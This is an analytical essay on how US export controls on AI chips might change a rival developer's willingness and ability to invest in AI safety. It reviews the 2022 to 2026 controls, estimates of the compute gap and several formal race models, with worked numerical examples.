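# Whether restricting a rival's compute makes it more or less careful about AI safety

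## What compute restrictions are and how they could change a rival's safety choices

Some analysts expect a competitor that loses access to AI chips to fall out of the race to build the most advanced AI. Others expect it to take a risk by spending less time and money on safety to stay in the race.

Both predictions concern compute, meaning the chips and computing time that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has limited the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it now also limits Chinese companies' rental of such chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues these controls, justifies them on national security grounds, most recently in a press release about remote access (BIS, 2026), so any change in how carefully Chinese developers test their models is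 a side effect. The same side effect could follow whenever a leader, the competitor ahead in capability, withholds compute from a laggard, the competitor behind, though the United States and China are the main case.

### What developers use compute for, and why governments can withhold it

The best-known use of compute is training, in which a developer runs a very large number of chips for weeks or months to produce one model. xAI used about 100,000 chips in Memphis, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Running the finished model for customers also takes chips. Researchers use compute for experiments too, testing changes on smaller models before they commit to a large one, and AI models now do a growing part of this research, which takes still more chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford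 to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain in speed is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Safety work draws on the same stock of chips. Testers run a model over and over to find out whether it will help with a cyberattack or deceive its users. Monitoring software runs alongside it after release, and researchers need to run experiments on how to make models behave. The testing, at least, looks cheap. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the budgets of two nonprofit evaluators, METR (about $5 million a year) and Apollo Research (about $15 million), and assumes a large company would spend $25 million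 on similar work. That would add about a thousandth to the cost of training a future model, which the post puts at $25 billion or more. This rough estimate leaves out safety research and the time a release spends waiting for results, and people at AI laboratories told the post's author that complexity and staff would account for most of the burden.

Losing chips does not affect all these uses equally. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any individual training run. A laggard can concentrate its best chips on one flagship model and give less compute to other uses, so the effect on safety depends on which uses it chooses to cut.

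Governments can withhold chips because few firms make them. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 percent of global AI compute capacity at the end of 2025, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, while the United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment. China has plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, so compute is one of the few scarce inputs that outsiders control. Ideas are much harder to withhold. Researchers publish them and take them to new jobs, spies can steal them, and a competitor can recover some of a model's abilities by querying it many times. Parrack thinks the US advantage in compute is large and durable, but calls the US lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can match it overnight by copying or stealing.

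### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Controls on chipmaking equipment for China began as early as 2019, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). In October 2022, the US government imposed a strict licence requirement on exports of advanced AI chips to anywhere in China.

Many of the later changes were meant to close gaps. A rule that took effect on 17 November 2023 revised the performance thresholds. It also required a licence to sell controlled chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay below the thresholds, but the government restricted it too in 2025. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* described the H20 as one of the last legal channels for AI hardware into China.

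The United States has also loosened some restrictions. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of compute to most countries and controlled some model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it loosened the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips.

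Meanwhile Chinese companies were renting US chips in data centres outside China, so that no chip had to enter the country. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese-owned companies abroad, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported. That dealt with chips such companies bought. The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with chips they rent, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its terms:

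- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence.
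- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence as well, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned customers, because BIS sees a risk that chips sent there will end up in Chinese hands.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule disappears from the books, including its category for model weights.

According to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, had stopped by the end of November.

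Enforcement has been less consistent than the rules. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, reports that the Commerce Department stalled for months before blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. Smuggling has also continued. The date of a rule therefore doesn't reliably show when Chinese developers lost compute, or how much, which makes it hard to tie a change in their behaviour to any one measure.

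### The size of the compute gap

The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI compute as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72 percent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which gives the lower figure. Parrack uses the higher one. The gap is growing, since the US share of newly acquired compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China holds about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, so a good part of its compute shortfall comes from having weaker chips.

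The future size of the gap depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group, which counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, expects a sixfold gap in 2027, or a twelvefold gap if Washington shut down smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. Under the same strict enforcement, the gap could be five to seventeen times by 2030, depending mainly on how fast China's own chip production grows. That production starts from a low base. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. The estimate is about 81,000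 H100 equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of the largest US site, with a wide margin of error.

Chip controls account for only part of the compute gap, because Chinese developers are also short of capital. Brookings, another Washington think tank, notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The gap in results is also far smaller than the gap in compute. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay, estimates that US laboratories lead Chinese ones by only six to nine months.

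### Five channels from lost compute to safety choices

A shortage on this scale could change a laggard's safety choices in at least five ways, some making it more careful and others less.

- Position: Chip controls push a competitor further back, and its incentives depend on where it ends up. A capable laggard, which could still win if it accepted more risk, has a reason to cut safety corners, that is, to spend less on safety or release earlier than it would without competitive pressure; a competitor with no chance left has no such reason. CSIS argued in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China could reach "critical mass" without matching US compute, though it expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030.
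- Budget: A developer with fewer chips has less to divide between safety and performance. Where safety work lowers the chance of winning (the safety-performance trade-off), the developer may take the loss mainly out of safety or spread it over both. It could easily protect a testing bill of a thousandth of training costs, but large safety experiments would be harder to defend.
- Hostility: Denial can make the leader look like an enemy and defeat look worse. Race models have a term for this, enmity: how bad a competitor considers its rival's victory to be, compared with a disaster that harms them both. China's Ministry of Commerce promptly condemned the November 2026 rule, but it complained of disrupted trade and supply chains, which is thin evidence that Beijing now fears defeat more than disaster.
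- Adaptation: Scarcity rewards efficiency and copying, including distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other axes of progress, partly because of such constraints. The effect on safety depends on whether they copy the safeguards along with the abilities, and on whether the savings go into testing or into the next model.
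- The leader's response: A longer lead gives the leader time, which it can spend on safety or on getting further ahead. Parrack argues that the United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its compute and put the rest into safety, security and deployment. Anthropic, a US developer, wants tighter controls so that democracies can secure a "commanding lead", and a laggard that expects the leader to use its lead for dominance has less reason to hold back.

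Much of the current argument in Washington for stricter controls rests on the last of these channels. By Rhodium Group's account, those who want speed limits on the most advanced AI reason that the United States can slow down only if China does too. Their opponents, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, reply that tighter controls would hasten China's self-reliance, which is a claim about adaptation. Neither argument shows how a Chinese developer would handle safety in the meantime.

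### Willingness, ability and total risk

People who argue about chip controls often confuse three outcomes. A rival's willingness to be safe is the share of its time, money and compute that it would choose to devote to safety under the pressure it faces. Its ability to be safe is how much safety it can achieve with that share, given its chips, staff and knowledge. Total risk is the chance that anyone's AI, including the leader's, causes a serious disaster.

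Chip controls can make a rival more reckless and still lower total risk if they make the rival much less likely to build a dangerous system. Let *p* be the chance that the rival builds a system capable of causing a disaster, and *d* the chance that such a system, once built, causes one. The rival contributes *p* × *d* to the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls *p* is 50 percent and *d* is 10 percent, so the rival contributes 5 percent. Controls cut *p* to 10 percent, but the rival responds by skimping on safety, and *d* triples to 30 percent. Its contribution falls to 3 percent. If the controls had cut *p* only to 30 percent, its contribution would have risen to 9 percent. When *d* triples, controls reduce the risk from that rival only if they cut *p* by more than two-thirds.

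The leader also contributes to the overall risk. Its contribution shrinks if it uses its lead to test more thoroughly and grows if it uses that lead to build dangerous systems sooner.

Whether real controls cut *p* by enough depends on the danger. American Action Forum concludes that controls slow an adversary but do not stop it, so *p* may be low this year and higher later. For some harms, the delay is already over. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, could break into six recent versions of Firefox in an offline test, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run it. Against that kind of danger, the care that a developer short of compute takes before release still matters a great deal. For systems that would need millions of chips, the developer's willingness to be safe may matter less than its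 ability to build them.

Outsiders also have trouble telling willingness from ability. A developer that publishes fewer safety tests after losing chips may have changed its priorities, or it may have the same priorities and too little compute. It uses less compute for safety in both cases. The share of its remaining compute that goes to safety falls only if its priorities have changed, and developers seldom publish that share.

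## Models of how far behind a rival must be before it gives up

A formal model avoids this difficulty because the modeller decides what the competitors want. The modeller gives each competitor a set of choices and a value for every outcome, then looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor could do better by changing only its own. The result is exact, but it applies to real governments and developers only as far as the assumptions do.

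Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that economists in the 1980s studied discouraged laggards using models of patent races in which firms watch each other's progress. The laggard in a patent race mainly decides whether to keep spending on research. Models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster, so the laggard can also stay in the race by skipping precautions.

### A longer lead makes the winner safer

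Several later models extend the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman; Oxford technical report 2013, journal article 2016), in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster, which happens with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

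Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader would like to be safe, but more safety lowers its score and makes it easier to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

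When enmity is 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.25, and the race ends in disaster three times out of four. A lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.75, and a lead of 0.8 or more removes the risk of disaster.

The model does not explicitly include compute, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as how quickly a team could develop the technology given its talent, money and other resources, and compute would fit that description. On this reading, denying a rival compute lengthens the lead and makes the winner safer. Greater hostility makes the winner less safe, but the model caps enmity at 1. A rival that starts at 0.8 can become at most a quarter more hostile, so a denial that lengthens the lead by more than a quarter still improves safety, unless the leader was already completely safe.

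The laggard does not become careful as it falls further behind. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) work out its safety level as (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.75 and the laggard's is 0.15. At that enmity, the laggard's safety never rises above 0.2, however long the lead grows. Its low safety does no damage in the model, because the laggard loses and losers cannot cause disasters.

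In practice, a laggard can cause harm without winning the race, for example by publishing an open-weight model able to break into web browsers, as Z.AI did. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety, the race in their model became more dangerous, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them. The result favouring compute denial therefore applies best to a single, decisive system that only the winner builds.

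Lower enmity would increase safety, as a longer lead would. Bova and colleagues examine a promise by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gave half to causes that the losers valued as highly as winning, enmity would effectively halve, and a given lead would support twice as much safety, up to the maximum.

### A capable laggard may gamble

The conclusion changes when a laggard can deploy a weaker technology early and has some chance of winning with it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper that they describe as preliminary, model two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and the race proceeds in rounds:

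1. Both states see both knowledge levels.
2. Each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology. The version can be as powerful as the state's knowledge level allows, or less powerful and therefore safer.
3. A deployment wins the race, causes a disaster that harms both states, or achieves nothing. If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and chance decides the order when the versions are equally powerful.
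4. If the race isn't over, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without any risk of disaster or failure. Below that level, the most powerful version a state can build has a disaster risk of δ₀, and a version one level below its knowledge has a smaller risk, δ₁. A laggard at level 1 can deploy the weak version only at risk δ₀, while a state at level 2 can get the same performance at risk δ₁. In one of the paper's illustrations, δ₀ is 11 percent and δ₁ is 1 percent.

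The other important quantity is σ₁, the chance that deploying the weak version neither wins nor causes a disaster. The chance that it does one or the other, and so ends the race, is 1 − σ₁, which Stafford and colleagues call "low-tech performance". That term is easy to mistake for the chance of winning, which for a laggard at level 1 is 1 − σ₁ − δ₀, assuming the leader hasn't ended the race first.

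The payoffs are 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster, which is the Oxford model's scale moved down by one. Enmity (*e*) is always below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

The central result, Proposition 2, compares a gap (one state at level 2 and the other at level 1) with a tie (both at level 2). It holds when δ₁ is low, δ₀ is intermediate and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. What matters is the product *e*(1 − σ₁), enmity multiplied by the chance that the weak version ends the race:

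- If the product is above a threshold τ, the gap is riskier than the tie. The laggard deploys the weak version at risk δ₀, whereas after catching up it would run only the risk δ₁.
- If the product lies between 2δ₁ and τ, the tie is riskier. The laggard waits as long as it is behind, and both states deploy once they are level.
- If the product is 2δ₁ or less, neither state deploys before it has mastered the technology, and there is no risk in either case.

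The figure 2δ₁ comes from the choice a tied state faces between waiting and deploying the weak version. If both sides wait, each has an even chance of winning later, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Deploying the weak version removes that expected loss with probability 1 − σ₁ but carries a disaster risk of δ₁, so it is worth doing only if *e*(1 − σ₁)/2 is greater than δ₁.

A laggard with a poor chance of catching up expects to lose more by waiting. According to the paper, "capable but frustrated laggards are dangerously motivated to take risks". The leader may then also take more risks to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

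The result still holds when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and in races with more than two competitors. Another variant removes the perfectly safe third level, which makes it possible to compare small and large gaps. In that variant, the large gap is the most dangerous position when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest when either is low. This variant most closely resembles chip controls, because they usually widen an existing gap.

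### A simplified example

This simplified example, which is not in the paper, reduces the model to one decision. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, so waiting is worth −*e*. If it deploys now, a disaster worth −1 occurs with probability δ₀. With probability σ₁, nothing happens and it loses later, which is worth −*e*. Otherwise it wins, which is worth 0. Deploying is therefore worth −δ₀ − σ₁*e*, which is better than waiting whenever *e*(1 − σ₁) is greater than δ₀.

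The table applies this rule with δ₀ at 0.11, before and after a denial of compute.

| Situation | Enmity *e* | 1 − σ₁ | Chance of winning | *e*(1 − σ₁) | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.112 | Deploys |
| After denial | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.096 | Waits |
| After denial, with more enmity | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.114 | Deploys |

In the first row, the laggard accepts an 11 percent chance of disaster for a 3 percent chance of victory because it considers defeat nearly as bad as disaster. When denial lowers its chance of winning to 1 percent, it no longer takes the risk. But if denial also makes the laggard much more hostile, it takes the risk even for a 1 percent chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is again 11 percent.

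By the same rule, a more hostile laggard must fall further behind before it gives up. It stops gambling when its chance of winning falls below (1 − *e*)/*e* times its chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it stops once disaster is more likely than victory. With 0.8, it continues until victory is only a quarter as likely as disaster, and with 0.95, until victory is about one-nineteenth as likely.

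This simple rule comes close to the full model in a case where the two can be compared. In one of the paper's illustrations, *e* is 0.3 and 1 − σ₁ is 0.5, so under the rule the laggard stops deploying when δ₀ rises above 15 percent. In the full model, it stops at about 17 percent. For the values in the table, Proposition 2 only bounds τ between 0.02 and 0.15. The exact points at which the laggard changes its decision in the example therefore aren't predictions of the full model, still less of China's behaviour.

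The example also assumes that the leader's victory would be safe. A laggard that expects the leader to cause a disaster has more to lose by waiting, which has the same effect on its choice as greater enmity. If *e* = 0.80 and 1 − σ₁ = 0.13, the product is 0.104 and the laggard waits. If the laggard also believes that the leader's victory has a 25 percent chance of ending in disaster, its expected loss from waiting rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The product becomes 0.1105, and the laggard deploys. A denial policy may therefore require the laggard to have some trust in the leader's safety work.

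People may not make these calculations. In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

### What rivals know about each other

In the models so far, each side knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. Governments rarely know this, because they are unsure how many chips a rival has and nobody outside a laboratory knows how well its latest experiments went.

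Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the Oxford model to cover this uncertainty. They also drop the rule that the highest score always wins. Instead, a competitor's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two scores and on a number *m*, the decisiveness of the race. A competitor whose score is 0.2 below its rival's wins about 45 percent of the time if *m* is 1, and about 12 percent of the time if *m* is 10. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because reducing safety slightly then greatly improves a competitor's odds.

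The paper compares three situations. A race in which competitors know nobody's capability, including their own, is at most as dangerous as one in which each knows only its own. In the second situation, the weaker competitors cut the most safety corners. When everyone's capability is public, competitors that discover a large gap compete less, and those that discover a small one compete harder. Which of these effects is stronger depends on decisiveness (*m*). In the case the paper plots, with enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that.

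The effect of denying a rival compute depends heavily on whether information is public or private. With public information, as in the Oxford result, weakening the laggard lengthens the lead and makes the winner safer. With private information, two teams and a winner decided by score alone, each team's safety in Armstrong and colleagues' formula is its own capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity *e* is 0.8, a team whose capability falls from 0.90 to 0.45 cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.25. The team knows that it has become weaker but doesn't know that its rival is strong, so it takes risks to compensate.

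Chip controls fall between these cases because the rules are public, but the amount of compute the laggard has lost is partly secret. The formula also assumes that the other side's beliefs stay the same, and a widely reported export ban would change them. Still, the formula suggests that a laggard might take fewer risks if it had reliable information about how far behind it was.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the point with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would decide it was hopelessly behind. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could instead of giving up. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the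 Soviet Union had four.

The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is their example of a small gap that everyone could see. The United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. Argentina and Brazil were technically able to build nuclear weapons but were visibly far behind the nuclear powers, and they stayed out of the nuclear arms race.

These cases fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. The authors chose them as illustrations, and they mostly show whether a country raced, not whether it skipped precautions. The United States in 1957 was also rich enough to respond to bad news by spending more, which is harder for a laggard short of chips.

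### Laggards that never drop out

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that holds back delays deployment but keeps learning, at no cost. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) makes research costly and lets competitors stop. Each round of research may produce a discovery, but may also cause a failure that harms both sides. After an unknown number of discoveries, one side reaches "transformative AI" and wins.

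Sometimes a laggard that falls far enough behind drops out for good. In other cases it carries on however far behind it is, because ordinary AI advances are profitable. In one of the paper's examples, a round of research costs 1, and the failures it may cause add an average of 0.25 to the laggard's costs. The round has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery worth 0.45 in every later round. With the paper's discount rate, those benefits are worth 8.55 today, so a round of research returns 3.42 on average for a total cost of 1.25, even if the laggard has no chance of reaching transformative AI first.

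Denying compute to this laggard could still drive it out, but would have to cut the chance of a discovery by almost two-thirds. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism seems realistic for China, where developers compete to find uses and customers for their models as well as to build the most advanced one. A Chinese laboratory might accept that it won't be first and keep building and releasing models. The theoretical model doesn't include spending on safety, so it can't show how carefully such a laboratory would work.

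A very long lead can also prevent an agreement. Stafford and Trager consider deals in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some technology in return, and they count a decision not to impose export controls as sharing. In the same example, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal because it still hopes to win. When the laggard is two discoveries behind, both sides accept. When it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it no longer fears the laggard enough to share technology with it.

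The danger of a shared disaster may not restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies a race already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and each side expects the other to deploy if it doesn't. A disaster harms both sides equally whoever causes it, so the harm lowers the value of both deploying and waiting, and cancels out when a competitor compares the two. Making the disaster worse only widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy even though they expect the result to be bad, which Tan calls the "suicide region". It doesn't delay deployment.

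In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that waits can prevent a disaster by giving both sides time to master the technology, but in Tan's model the rival deploys anyway. A laggard that sees the leader rushing ahead is closer to Tan's case, and pushing that laggard further behind would not by itself make it more careful.

### From knowledge levels to chips

None of these models contains a variable for compute. In a note, Stafford and colleagues say that hardware, like algorithms, engineers and data, probably works much as knowledge does in their model. Applying Proposition 2 to chip controls is therefore an interpretation, and there are several ways to do it.

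If a lack of chips keeps the laggard at level 1 while the leader moves to level 2, denying it chips turns a tie into a gap, which can make a hostile laggard dangerous. If denial makes the laggard's weak version less likely to succeed, it lowers 1 − σ₁ and encourages the laggard to wait. Losing chips could also reduce testing and so raise δ₀, which may discourage deployment. In the paper's low-enmity illustration, overall risk drops when δ₀ rises past about 17 percent, because the laggard then finds deployment too dangerous. This effect requires the laggard to know how dangerous its system has become, and a developer that has cut its testing may not know. Which of these changes is largest depends on how the laggard divides its remaining chips between performance and safety, and the model does not include that choice.

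Other assumptions limit what the result can say about a particular policy:

- Knowledge comes in whole levels. The main model has one size of gap, so it cannot say whether a lead of six months or two years is the dangerous one. The authors suggest that a laggard may become more careful as the gap shrinks, without having to close it completely.
- Knowledge grows at a fixed rate, the same for both sides, and research takes no effort. Slowing a rival's research, which is the main purpose of chip controls, is therefore something the model cannot represent. The authors expect that in a race where a laggard can drop out, corner-cutting would be worst around the point where it is about to do so.
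- Where the model has several equilibria, the paper reports the safest. The difference between the safest and the most dangerous is largest when the incentive to take risks is moderate, because each side then holds back only if it expects the other to. If denial damages that expectation, the outcome could be worse than the reported one.
- Each side responds to the current knowledge levels and ignores what the other did earlier. Fudenberg and Koh show why this matters. In their model of two equal firms, each can stop developing and see whether the other stops too. If they see it immediately, competition can push the technology only up to a certain point. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

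Falling behind can affect how careful a rival is about safety, and the effect can reverse as the gap grows. This result is the most likely to hold under better assumptions, but the exact turning point depends on quantities that nobody has measured for the United States or China.

Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries could make a dangerous race between great powers safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Either could work in their model, but they "caution against an overly general interpretation" and think that reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy the riskiest technologies, may work better. They also warn that a laggard with little chance of success will act more recklessly as it starts to catch up. If so, a government that relaxes long-standing chip controls could create the same danger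 as one that tightens them.

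## Models of compute as a budget shared by safety and performance

The models described so far leave out how a developer divides its compute between making a system capable and making it safe, the choice that chip controls affect most directly. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model a race in which developers make that choice. They find that losing compute can make competitors safer or more dangerous, depending mainly on how fast the cost of safety rises as systems become more capable.

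### The two equations

Each competitor buys compute at a price *r* per unit. It uses an amount Xp to improve performance and an amount Xs to improve safety, with these results:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

- *p* is performance. *B* is how productive the competitor is at turning compute into performance, and β is how strongly performance responds to more compute. At β = 0.5, four times the compute doubles performance.
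- *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster. If *s* is 9, the odds are 9 to 1 and the chance of a disaster is 10 percent. *A* is how productive safety work is, and α is how strongly safety responds to more compute.
- θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the competitor spends more on safety. At θ = 0, performance makes no difference.

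A high θ means a large "safety tax", a term that Jensen and colleagues take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The tax is the extra cost of deploying a system that shares human values instead of an equally capable one that doesn't. It could be small or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that crashed often.

A competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with twice its rival's performance wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each competitor loses an amount *d*. Competitors all choose at the same time and pay for the compute they use. There is no enmity between them, in the sense that a loser doesn't mind who has won.

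### Halving the compute

Putting the first equation into the second gives s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ). Compute for safety raises the odds with strength α, and compute for performance lowers them with strength θβ. If a competitor multiplies both amounts by the same number *c*, then

s(cXs, cXp) = c^(α−θβ)·s(Xs, Xp)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds start at 9 to 1, and a developer loses half its compute but divides the rest in the same proportions as before. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 and the odds fall to about 7.6 to 1, because the cut in safety work outweighs the benefit of having a weaker system. If θ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25 and the odds rise to about 10.7 to 1, because the weaker system is so much easier to make safe that this more than offsets the cut in safety work.

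Competitors would also change how they divide their compute. Suppose two identical competitors can each cause a disaster, *d* is half the prize, and the price of compute roughly doubles, so that each buys half as much. Solving the model for these invented values shows that at θ = 0.5 both raise the share they spend on safety from 33 to 36 percent, and the odds fall only to 8.0. At θ = 1.5 they cut the share from 50 to 46 percent, and the odds rise only to 9.7. Both changes occur because extra safety work is worth more when the odds are worse. The new split reduces the effect of the lost compute but does not reverse it.

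Jensen and colleagues' general rule (their Claim 1) is that when competitors are identical and pay the same price, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When α and β are equal, the threshold is θ = 1.

### A higher price for one side only

Claim 1 describes a worldwide shortage, but chip controls raise the price for one side, a case the paper covers in less detail. One of its graphs holds the first competitor's price at 1 and varies the second's. Where the second competitor pays more than the first, raising its price further makes a safe outcome more likely unless θ is low. Jensen's blog post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* reports the same pattern for two competitors who differ in how much they fear a disaster. Raising the price for either one makes a disaster more likely at θ = 0.5 and less likely at θ = 1.5.

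Neither source gives figures for each side's choices. The table shows figures calculated from the same invented values as before, with *A* set so that both sides start at odds of 9 to 1.

| θ | Price for the denied side | Leader's odds | Denied side's odds | Denied side's compute spent on safety | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Same as the leader's | 9.0 | 9.0 | 33% | 81% |
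| 0.5 | 2 times | 9.3 | 7.8 | 35% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10.4 | 5.8 | 46% | 78% |
| 1.5 | Same as the leader's | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 2 times | 9.5 | 9.4 | 45% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 11.8 | 11.5 | 36% | 85% |

The leader becomes safer in every case, because it can win with less effort. The side denied compute becomes less safe at θ = 0.5 and safer at θ = 1.5.

The share of compute that the denied side spends on safety moves in the opposite direction from how safe it is. At θ = 0.5 and ten times the price, it spends a larger share on safety than before but is much more dangerous, because it has so little compute to spend. At θ = 1.5, it cuts the share and becomes safer. An outsider who judged safety by the share alone would be wrong in both cases.

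Under Claim 2, a much bigger advantage can bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to certainty, provided one competitor's compute is cheap enough, its rivals' is not, and competitors lose something in a disaster (*d* is above 0). The rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured competitor can shift its attention from performance to safety. A small subsidy may instead make a safe outcome less likely. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen writes that safety can be especially bad when one side is only slightly ahead, since the laggard may find it worthwhile to catch up by trading safety for performance. The capable laggard in the previous section behaves in much the same way.

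Jensen and colleagues showed Claim 2 for subsidies, and it applies to chip controls only by analogy. A subsidy gives the favoured side more compute to spend on safety, whereas controls on a rival take away competitive pressure but give the leader no extra chips. This is why the leader's odds in the table rise only from 9 to about 10 or 12 even when its rival pays ten times as much.

### Disasters caused by the winner or by anyone

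The chances in the table apply when any competitor can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If two competitors each have odds of 9 to 1 of avoiding a disaster, each has a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, and the chance that both do is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. Jensen and colleagues also solve the model for the case where only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the Oxford model. The chance of a safe outcome is then the average of the competitors' chances, weighted by how likely each is to win.

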